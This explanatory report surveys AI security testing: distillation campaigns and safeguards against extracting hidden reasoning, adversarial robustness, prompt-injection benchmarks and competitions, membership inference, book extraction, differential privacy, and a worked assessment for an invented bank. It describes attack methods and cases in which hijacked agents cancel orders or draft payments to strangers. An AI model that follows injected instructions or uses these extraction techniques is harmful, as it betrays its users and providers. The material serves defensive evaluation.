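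Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their large volumes of repetitive prompts on a few valuable subjects. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. It identified the laboratories by matching request metadata with other information, such as the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

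The figure of 16 million counts only exchanges that Anthropic found and attributed, so it leaves out any campaign the company missed. It also does not measure how much the laboratories' models improved. Anthropic says other companies corroborated some of its attributions, but readers cannot check them because its post does not include the underlying records. In some of the exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, apparently to provide scores for reinforcement learning, which is not copying in the usual sense. A model trained on such scores does not imitate Claude's text, so a watermark in that text would probably not carry over.

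In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that new safeguards had reduced the number of reasoning tokens copiers were extracting from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Reasoning tokens make up the text Claude writes while working towards an answer.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, limits on moving reasoning between accounts, bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API also no longer lets new accounts edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a record of Claude's reasoning partway through a conversation. For the newest models, this restriction applies to every account. Anthropic acknowledges that customers also had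 legitimate reasons to make such edits.

The fall of 90% or more is Anthropic's own estimate, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a laboratory switched to a method that Anthropic had not noticed, the estimated fall would grow even though the copying continued. The estimate also covers only reasoning, not ordinary answers, which customers still receive and can train on.

Anthropic says the safety system's false positive rate is less than 0.1%. The effect on customers depends on whether the company counted requests or accounts. If it counted requests, a service that handled a billion innocent ones could wrongly block up to a million. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, so the safeguards reduce its revenue even when they work as intended.

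OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, reports that since early July a group had been extracting the full reasoning of the company's models, which customers see only in summary. The group manipulated its exchanges with the models until they revealed the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports internal tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9%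 to 0.9%. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

The improvement would matter against someone who needs a lot of data, because collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 185,000 attempts at a success rate of 54%, but 50 million at 0.2%. However, a low average could hide a rare technique that worked every time, and an attacker who discovered it would use nothing else. OpenAI's attackers adapted to the defences, which makes the test stronger than one with a fixed list of attacks, but they could only use techniques that OpenAI's system could find.

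According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, OpenAI strengthened its protections in August after the paper *Stolen Thoughts* described an attack that affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The security company Xint then found a flaw that these protections had missed, and recovered hidden reasoning through a feature that compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not train a model on what it recovered, so it showed that the reasoning could leak but not how useful it would have been to a copier.

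OpenAI has studied whether hiding a model's reasoning protects its cybersecurity skills from being copied. It trained students from the same pretrained model, some on the exact reasoning and others only on what customers can see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. Asianet Newsable reports that the students with the exact reasoning generally did better, and that some of their advantage remained after further reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning makes a copy worse, but a copier can still learn plenty from what customers see. Programming may be particularly hard to protect this way, since Jiang's student learned it just as well without the reasoning. MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest of the three in Anthropic's February report, concentrated on programming and the use of tools.

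OpenAI also says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. This figure indicates how much effort both sides are making, but not which side is succeeding, because resellers replace banned accounts with new ones.

### Is it theft?

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method (Fortune, 2026), but it accuses the laboratories of using fake accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its ban on access from China to acquire abilities that had been expensive to develop. OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that a copy may learn dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, although a laboratory that copies a model can add its own safeguards.

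The companies making these accusations compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic used its February post to argue for restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and claimed that the laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It gave no measurement to support this. Testing the claim would require comparing a laboratory's model with a version trained without Claude's answers, which only the laboratory could do. In October, Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Z.ai, of trying to copy Claude's abilities while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, The Straits Times reported.

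Critics can also point out that AI companies trained their own models on the work of writers and programmers who had not agreed to it. On this view, a laboratory that pays for a model's answers and trains its own model on them is doing much the same thing. The comparison is weaker if the laboratory lied about who it was or tricked the model into revealing text that its owner had withheld.

The law on distillation is unsettled. LawAI, a research institute, argued in a commentary that trade secret law fits distillation poorly. The law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. LawAI considers the providers' best argument to be that mass copying takes unusual measures, such as coordinated networks of accounts, which let the copier learn more than a normal customer could. It added that the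 case would be different if copiers could obtain full reasoning that the provider does not publish.

OpenAI's September disclosure describes an attempt to do that. If OpenAI can prove who was responsible, it may have a stronger claim than a provider whose ordinary answers were copied. Hiding reasoning could therefore help a provider in court even if the protection sometimes fails, because it is evidence that the provider tried to keep the reasoning secret. A breach-of-contract claim may be harder to bring against a laboratory that bought access from a reseller, since the laboratory can argue that it never accepted the provider's terms.

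A laboratory may also be able to train on a model's answers without querying it. Jiang gives the early example of Vicuna, an open model that researchers trained on 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. A reseller or an app that passes its customers' requests to a model can also keep the conversations and sell them. According to The Tribune, Anthropic has said that some questions put to Moonshot's Kimi models were passed to Claude. If so, Moonshot could have recorded Claude's answers.

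Monitoring an API cannot stop trade in such logs. The queries come from real users asking their own questions, so a detector has nothing unusual to find, and LADS has little effect because the users ask about many different subjects. Providers can forbid resellers to sell conversations, but they can enforce the ban only if they discover the sale. Hidden reasoning stays out of the logs as long as the protection works. A watermark would remain in the recorded answers, but whether it could still be detected in a model trained on them depends on their share of the training data and whether anyone had rewritten them first.

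## How are models tested for adversarial inputs, prompt injection and leaks of training data?

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model may have goals other than copying it, such as making a classifier mislabel an image, getting an agent to follow instructions in a stranger's email, or getting a chatbot to reproduce its training data. Testers measure these risks in different ways, but for all of them a good average result can hide a serious weakness.

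### Accuracy on the worst input

An ordinary test of an image classifier counts the images it labels correctly. *Accuracy under attack*, or robust accuracy, counts an image only if the classifier correctly labels both the original and every altered version within a set distance of it.

The most common version of this test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8. People barely notice such changes, but their effects on a model's output add up. A simple classifier might rescale the values to between 0 and 1, multiply each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. Changing one value by 8 would move the total by only 0.0003, but changing all of them by 8, each in the harmful direction, would move it by 0.96.

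Each value can take up to 17 settings, so a photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. That is too many to check, so the tester has to search for one the model gets wrong. A tester who has the weights can calculate the *gradient*, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's error. They move every value a little in the direction that increases the error, pull back any past the limit, and repeat.

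A tester without access to a model's weights has to rely on queries. They can make random changes to an input and keep those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. If the model returns only a category, they can start with an image it misclassifies and gradually make it more like the original, keeping only the changes that leave it misclassified.

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model any harder to fool, so a good test includes attacks that use the gradient and attacks that don't. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes both kinds. An ordinary network on the leaderboard classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.00% under attack.

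*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 defended models, the newest from 2024, with undefended ones. The table covers the three tests that limit how much each colour value can change.

| Test | Largest change to a value | Defended models, no attack (average) | Defended models, under attack (average) | Best undefended model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
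| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.28% under attack. The best undefended model classified 99.5% correctly without an attack. If all mistakes are equally bad and every attack on the undefended model succeeds, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. A filter that people constantly try to evade might receive that many altered images, but a photo album would not.

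The gap in ordinary accuracy is partly due to the older designs of many of the defended models. When Bunzel compared defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

A search for adversarial inputs can miss some, so the measured accuracy under attack may be too high. A *robustness certificate* avoids this problem because it is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated distance of a particular input can alter the model's answer. One way to get a certificate is to calculate, across all inputs within that distance, the lowest score the right category could receive and the highest score any other category could receive. If the right category's lowest score is larger, no attack, known or new, can succeed within that distance.

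These calculations are conservative, so they fail to certify some images that are safe. If a tester can certify the correct answer for 60 of 100 images and an attack defeats the model on 25, the true accuracy under attack is between 60% and 75%. A certificate does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as a sticker on a road sign.

This approach is hard to apply to language models because no simple measure of the difference between two texts tracks the difference in their meaning. A paraphrase can change every word of a sentence but keep its meaning, which adding just "not" would reverse. Developers therefore usually count successful jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate evaluations for fixed jailbreak prompts and for attempts that continue over several turns.

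### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection reaches an agent through the content it reads during normal work. When a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, the surrounding software pastes the emails into the model's context. If the model follows an instruction hidden in one of them, the software carries out the resulting command with the user's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is and can send the same email to a thousand people.

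Testers hide instructions in a simulated email, file or web page and check whether the agent follows them. They also need to check whether it finishes the user's task, because an agent that stopped working whenever it read an email would have an attack success rate of zero but couldn't do the user's work.

*INFUSE* (2026), a 40-task benchmark from October, measures both how often attacks succeed and how many user tasks a model still completes. A language model acting as judge found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Only 8.4% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but injected text cut the share of user tasks it completed from 75.0% to 52.6%. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 33.8% of the time, whereas its task completion fell less, from 77.5% to 62.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks about four times as secure on attack success alone, but an attacker who only wanted to disrupt someone's work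 would have done better against it.

The task scores depend heavily on how success is measured. With no attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks according to the judge model, but only 37.5% according to automatic checks of the results.

A buyer cannot tell from an agent's average task completion rate and average attack success rate how often it completes a task while resisting an attack. If it completes 60% of tasks and attacks succeed 20% of the time, it could be doing both in anywhere from 40% to 60% of runs. Benchmarks should report that share directly.

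People can find attacks that a fixed benchmark lacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

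Those rates count every attempt, including ones that contestants abandoned after seeing the agent's response. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for judging. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues consider the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess both. But the averages include beginners' attempts, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert with the same information could probably do better than the average.

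### What developers publish

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turns attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

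Scores from different editions of the benchmark are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts in July, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Its rate in September was 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks and started testing the model with Anthropic's misuse filters switched on.

All these attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. After training on 40 coding scenarios, Shade made 200 attempts at each one. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended thinking on. "Probes" are detectors that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

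| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Older Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% and changed how the models ranked. Anthropic calls the threat model highly permissive because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task or make 200 attempts unnoticed. With the probes switched on, the stronger Shade attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

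When Fable 5.1 ran without probes, every successful attack in this test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filters pass requests to Opus 4.8 when they flag possible dangerous cybersecurity work, and it handled about 64% of requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This suggests that a safeguard against misuse passed requests to a model that was easier to hijack. However, the filters selected which requests to pass on, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8.

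In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 environments when it had both the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the two filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's tables for Fable 5.1 give attack success but not task success, so readers cannot tell from them whether it has a problem like the one *INFUSE* found in Claude Haiku 4.5.

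OpenAI has published less detail. VentureBeat reported in June that the card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score, covering only known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. The card for GPT-5.6 distinguished between attack routes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

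### Was this record in the training data?

The simplest membership inference test measures the model's *loss* on a record, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Models tend to have lower loss on text they trained on, but they also have low loss on proverbs and other predictable text, whether or not that exact copy was in the training data.

A stronger attack, LiRA, corrects for this by training many *reference models*, some with the record and some without it. Suppose the loss on the record averages 2.0 for models trained with it and 2.6 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. A loss of 2.1 from the suspect model is then about 20 times as likely if the record was in its training data as if it was not.

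Training so many models is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, note that researchers had therefore used either weak attacks on large models, which performed close to chance, or strong attacks on small models, whose results did not carry over to larger ones. Hayes and colleagues scaled LiRA up to models with 1 billion parameters, still far smaller than frontier models, and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens.

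Average accuracy is a poor way to judge these tests. Imagine two tests that examine 10,000 people's records from the training set and 10,000 from outside it:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training set that it flags | 100 | 6,000 |
| People outside it that it wrongly flags | 0 | 4,000 |
| Average accuracy | 50.5% | 60% |

Test A identifies 100 people in the training set with certainty, even though it appears barely better than guessing. Test B appears better, but 40% of the people it flags were never in the training set, so anyone it flags can plausibly deny having been in it.

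Testers should therefore report the true positive rate, the share of training records correctly identified, at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They need many records from outside the training set, because with only 1,000, one false positive already gives a rate of 0.1%.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with several existing attacks that try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. In one set of results, most of the existing attacks had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. When they wrongly flagged 10% of the records outside the training data, they correctly flagged about 14% to 18% of the records in it. An attacker would learn little about a typical record this way, but results at a 10% false positive rate can't show whether these attacks could identify a few records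 with near certainty.

### Getting a model to recite its training data

A verbatim extraction test gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues the passage word for word. With an open model, the tester can calculate the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the continuation about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about 0.5% of the time, so a tester would almost certainly miss the leak in a single attempt but would probably find it in a few hundred.

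*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. Memorisation varied widely between books and models. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books, and a few in full, while smaller models had memorised less.

Commercial models have filters and post-training that might prevent them from reciting their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of them on 14 books, usually starting with words from the opening of each book. The researchers recovered all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They consider their results a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised, since they made only one attempt in most experiments. They also decline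 to rank the providers, because 14 books are too few and the services change over time.

Famous books probably occur many times in web data, as whole copies and as quotations, which makes them easier to memorise. A test on novels is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has memorised a private email that occurs only once.

### Planted records and differential privacy

Developers can test for leaks of rare records by planting some, known as *canaries*. They invent many records, such as locker codes for people who do not exist, and add a randomly chosen half to the training data. After training, they check whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the planted records than to the ones they held back. Because they know which records were planted, they can measure the test's true positive rate at a low false positive rate after a single training run. They can also plant some records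 once and others ten or 100 times to see how much repetition it takes for the model to memorise them.

After planting a six-digit code in the training data, a tester can rank all one million possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each. A code that the model has not memorised will rank around 500,000th on average. If the planted code ranks first, an attacker could extract it from the model.

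A test with planted records can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out, because a better attack might find more. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds against every attack. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

In other words, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. The same limit applies to membership inference, so the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. If δ is negligible and an attacker wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders, the limits are:

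| ε | Largest share of members the attacker can find |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | Nearly 100% |

A developer who advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 therefore guarantees very little protection against this attack, although the model may leak much less than the guarantee allows.

Planted records can expose a false privacy claim. If a developer claims an ε of 1, a test should flag planted records at most about 2.7 times as often as held-back ones. If it flags 200 of 10,000 planted records and only 10 of 10,000 held-back ones, the ratio is 20, so the training code probably has a bug.

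Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise to the combined change. The noise hides any one person's contribution, but it also hides patterns that occur in only a few examples, so the model learns less about rare subjects. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but require more computing.

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch using differential privacy with an ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data, but the privacy training left the model only about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, so a person whose details appear on hundreds of pages gets much weaker protection.

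## How is a whole security assessment planned and judged?

A security assessment combines tests like these to decide whether a particular system is fit to deploy. The assessment team first lists what it has to protect, describes the likely attackers, chooses attacks and measures, and sets pass marks. It then attacks the system with all the defences switched on. Afterwards it reports the limits of its findings, fixes the failures and tests again.

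This example uses an invented bank and invented figures. The bank downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on two million customer records and offers it through an API to budgeting apps. A customer can ask an app how much they spent on rent, or tell it to pay a bill. The model then looks up the customer's account and, if needed, drafts a payment. A filter screens incoming text for hidden instructions, and a separate classifier scores each payment for signs of fraud.

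### Assets and threats

The bank begins with an inventory of its assets, which include the downloaded model, the fine-tuned weights, the customer records, the filter, the logs and the link to the payments system. ETSI requires the inventory to record how assets connect. When the bank traces these connections, it finds that its model reads payment references, the short messages people attach to money they send. A stranger with no access to the API can therefore send text to the model by paying a customer a penny and writing the text in the payment reference.

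The bank can start its list of threats from MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes the catalogue. The July 2026 version groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration, and labels each technique by maturity. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. Training data poisoning, tampered models from outside suppliers and model extraction are all realized, while membership inference is only feasible.

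The bank should still test for membership inference. The maturity label describes what attackers have done so far, not how much damage a technique could do to a particular organisation, and a bank that trained a model on customer records has more to lose than most.

A team can also use the catalogue to find threats it has overlooked, such as cost harvesting, in which an attacker sends expensive requests to run up the victim's computing bill. The bank deals with this by capping what each API account can spend in a day. The team needs to check the catalogue regularly, because MITRE now updates it monthly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including JPMorganChase and Lloyds contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

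"Prompt injection" is too vague a threat to test. The bank defines the threat as a stranger who can send small payments to a customer and wants the model to pay the stranger from that customer's account. From this definition, the testers know what they may do and what counts as a success.

### Budgets and pass marks

The number of tries an attacker gets should depend on what would stop them in practice. The bank's fraud controls block a sender after 32 small payments to the same customer, so a stranger gets 32 tries. A budgeting app can send 10,000 queries before the bank reviews its account, so an attacker trying to copy the model through the app gets 10,000 queries.

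Small success rates add up over repeated tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 27% chance of working at least once in 32 tries. The bank decides it could afford to compensate at most one in 100 of the customers a stranger targets, so it sets the pass mark at a 1% chance of at least one success in 32 tries. That means each try can succeed no more than about 0.03% of the time.

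Real tries are rarely independent. They can achieve less than the formula predicts, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of backdoored agents, or more if the attacker learns from each failure. The bank therefore has its testers run whole campaigns of 32 tries and counts the campaigns that succeed.

The bank writes down its pass marks before testing starts, because a team with a launch date can easily persuade itself that a disappointing result is good enough. It can still launch a system that misses a pass mark, but a senior manager from outside the project must sign a written justification. To pass, the model must also remain useful, completing at least 95% of a set of legitimate requests with the defences on.

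### Why fixed attack lists overstate security

Running a published list of attacks against the bank's system would take little effort, but a low success rate would be weak evidence of security. The attacks on such a list worked against earlier models, and developers have had time to train newer models to resist them. A real attacker can also see how the system responds and change the attack.

Defences for image classifiers have failed in this way for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three studies of adaptive attacks. The first evaded all ten detection methods it tested, the second got around seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and the third broke all 13 defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

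Defences for language models have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that change the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past the most resistant of four filters 71% of the time.

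These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence scores, which a stranger sending payment references could not see. But weaker attackers also do much better when they adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attackers could only observe the results and revise their text. Against a range of defences on a small Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

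Three of the defences in that study were also among the 12 that Nasr and colleagues had tested. Adaptive attacks on these three succeeded at most 50% of the time in that study, compared with 71% to 96% in the earlier tests. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and tasks, but a weaker attacker in the later study could also explain the gap. The success rate in an adaptive test is therefore best read as a minimum that a better attacker might exceed.

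Filtering a model's output with ordinary application code has held up against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The output filter, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The bank could use such a filter to block account numbers, whose format it knows, but a filter that recognises a paraphrased description of someone's finances would be much harder to write.

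Testing with fixed attacks also overstates how well privacy defences work. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that model inversion attacks recovered substantially more from defended models after simple changes. The bank's leak test therefore needs attackers who adapt too.

But a stronger attacker will not expose every flaw in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined a guardrail whose measured benefit depended on which text the testers put in one of its internal slots. With the same attacks, prompts and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four cases or in none, depending on that text. The bank should therefore test the complete system as customers will use it, and give its filter only the information it will have in service.

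### Testers and tools

The developers of a defence should try to break it first because they know it best, but they may still hold the assumptions that made it weak. ETSI recommends independent testers. The bank needs people who can attack language models, conventional security testers for its servers and API, and someone from its fraud team who knows how criminals trick customers into approving payments.

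The testers should know more than the attacker probably does. The bank gives them the design documents, the filter's code and scores, the logs, and test accounts for invented customers. An attacker might discover much of this over a year, but the testers may have only a few weeks. Knowing how a defence works can also make attacks more successful. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The bank also runs some campaigns in which the testers have only the stranger's knowledge, to estimate the risk at launch.

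Automated tools can repeat thousands of attacks after every change to a system. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started, includes ready-made evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. It works best on models that return a category or a score, so the bank uses it to search for small changes in a payment's amount or timing that make the fraud classifier label fraud as legitimate. MITRE ATLAS lists the toolbox as software that attackers can use, so the bank should assume that criminals can run the same tests. For the language model, the bank can use garak, a scanner that sends known types of attack, or Microsoft's PyRIT, which can use another model to write and revise attacks.

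People used to be clearly better than programs at finding new attacks on language models. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human contestants 100%. The comparison favoured the humans, because it set one program against the combined efforts of more than 500 contestants.

By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a model to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the model found more working attacks than the human contestants had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

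Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. They also tested GPT-5.6, which resisted every attack in a fixed set written by the human contestants. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, succeeded just under 4% of the time. That test left out OpenAI's system-level safeguards, so attacks on the finished product would probably succeed less often. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

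Automated attackers also vary. *SIR* (2026) broke computer-using agents more often with an attacker that carried lessons from task to task than with one that started from scratch each time. Pooling the results of several attackers therefore makes sense, because two attackers that each break half the scenarios may together break all of them, which an average of their success rates would hide. *Render Before Reading* (2026) pooled results on a benchmark that included a simulated banking agent, and counted a scenario as broken if any human or automated attack succeeded. People submitted 2,894 strategies for the banking tasks, and 386 of them worked against at least one model.

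At the invented bank, the automated attacker finds dozens of messages that make the model draft a payment to a stranger. The tester from the fraud team finds that the app requires customers to confirm each payment but has the model write the text they see, so a hijacked model could describe a payment to the stranger as an electricity bill.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the bank's testers log in as one customer and make 3,000 varied attempts to see another customer's account, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.1%, all 3,000 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time. In general, if an attack never succeeds in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 0.1%. A single success would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

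Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a busy service. If the API receives 200,000 such attempts a year, that rate would allow 200 leaks.

The 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. If all 3,000 attempts were in English, they are weak evidence about attacks in Polish. The trials must also be independent. If the testers wrote 30 attacks and made 100 slight variations of each, they may have only about 30 independent trials, with a bound of about 10%. The same formula would give 0.02% for the output filter that withstood 15,000 attacks, but those attacks built on one another, and a new attacker might think of something different.

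Scoring mistakes weaken the result further. If the program that checks the model's responses misses one leak in five, the bank's bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

For the payment threat, the bank treats each campaign of 32 tries as one trial. To show that the success rate is below 1%, it needs 299 campaigns without a success, the number given by Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

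Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, halving the rate would make a clean result less than twice as likely, even with 100,000 prompts. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare failures and rely on other kinds of evidence.

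Using more skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than running more prompts. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems but only 10% of sound ones. If it fails to break the bank's system, that is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that cause no failure in a test for failures that happen once in 1,000 tries. If a team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure to break the system provides no evidence, because it is equally likely to fail against either kind. These percentages are illustrative, and a bank would rarely know them for a real team. But it can ask how the team has performed against systems of known quality.

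### The bank's results

The bank's assessment produces these invented results:

| Threat | Test | Metric | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger steals money through a payment reference | 300 campaigns of 32 tries | Campaigns that end in a payment to the stranger | Upper bound of 1% | 141 at first, 0 after fixes | Launch with fixes |
| Customer sees another customer's account | 3,000 varied attempts | Successful attempts | 0 | 0 | Launch, with identity checks in the database |
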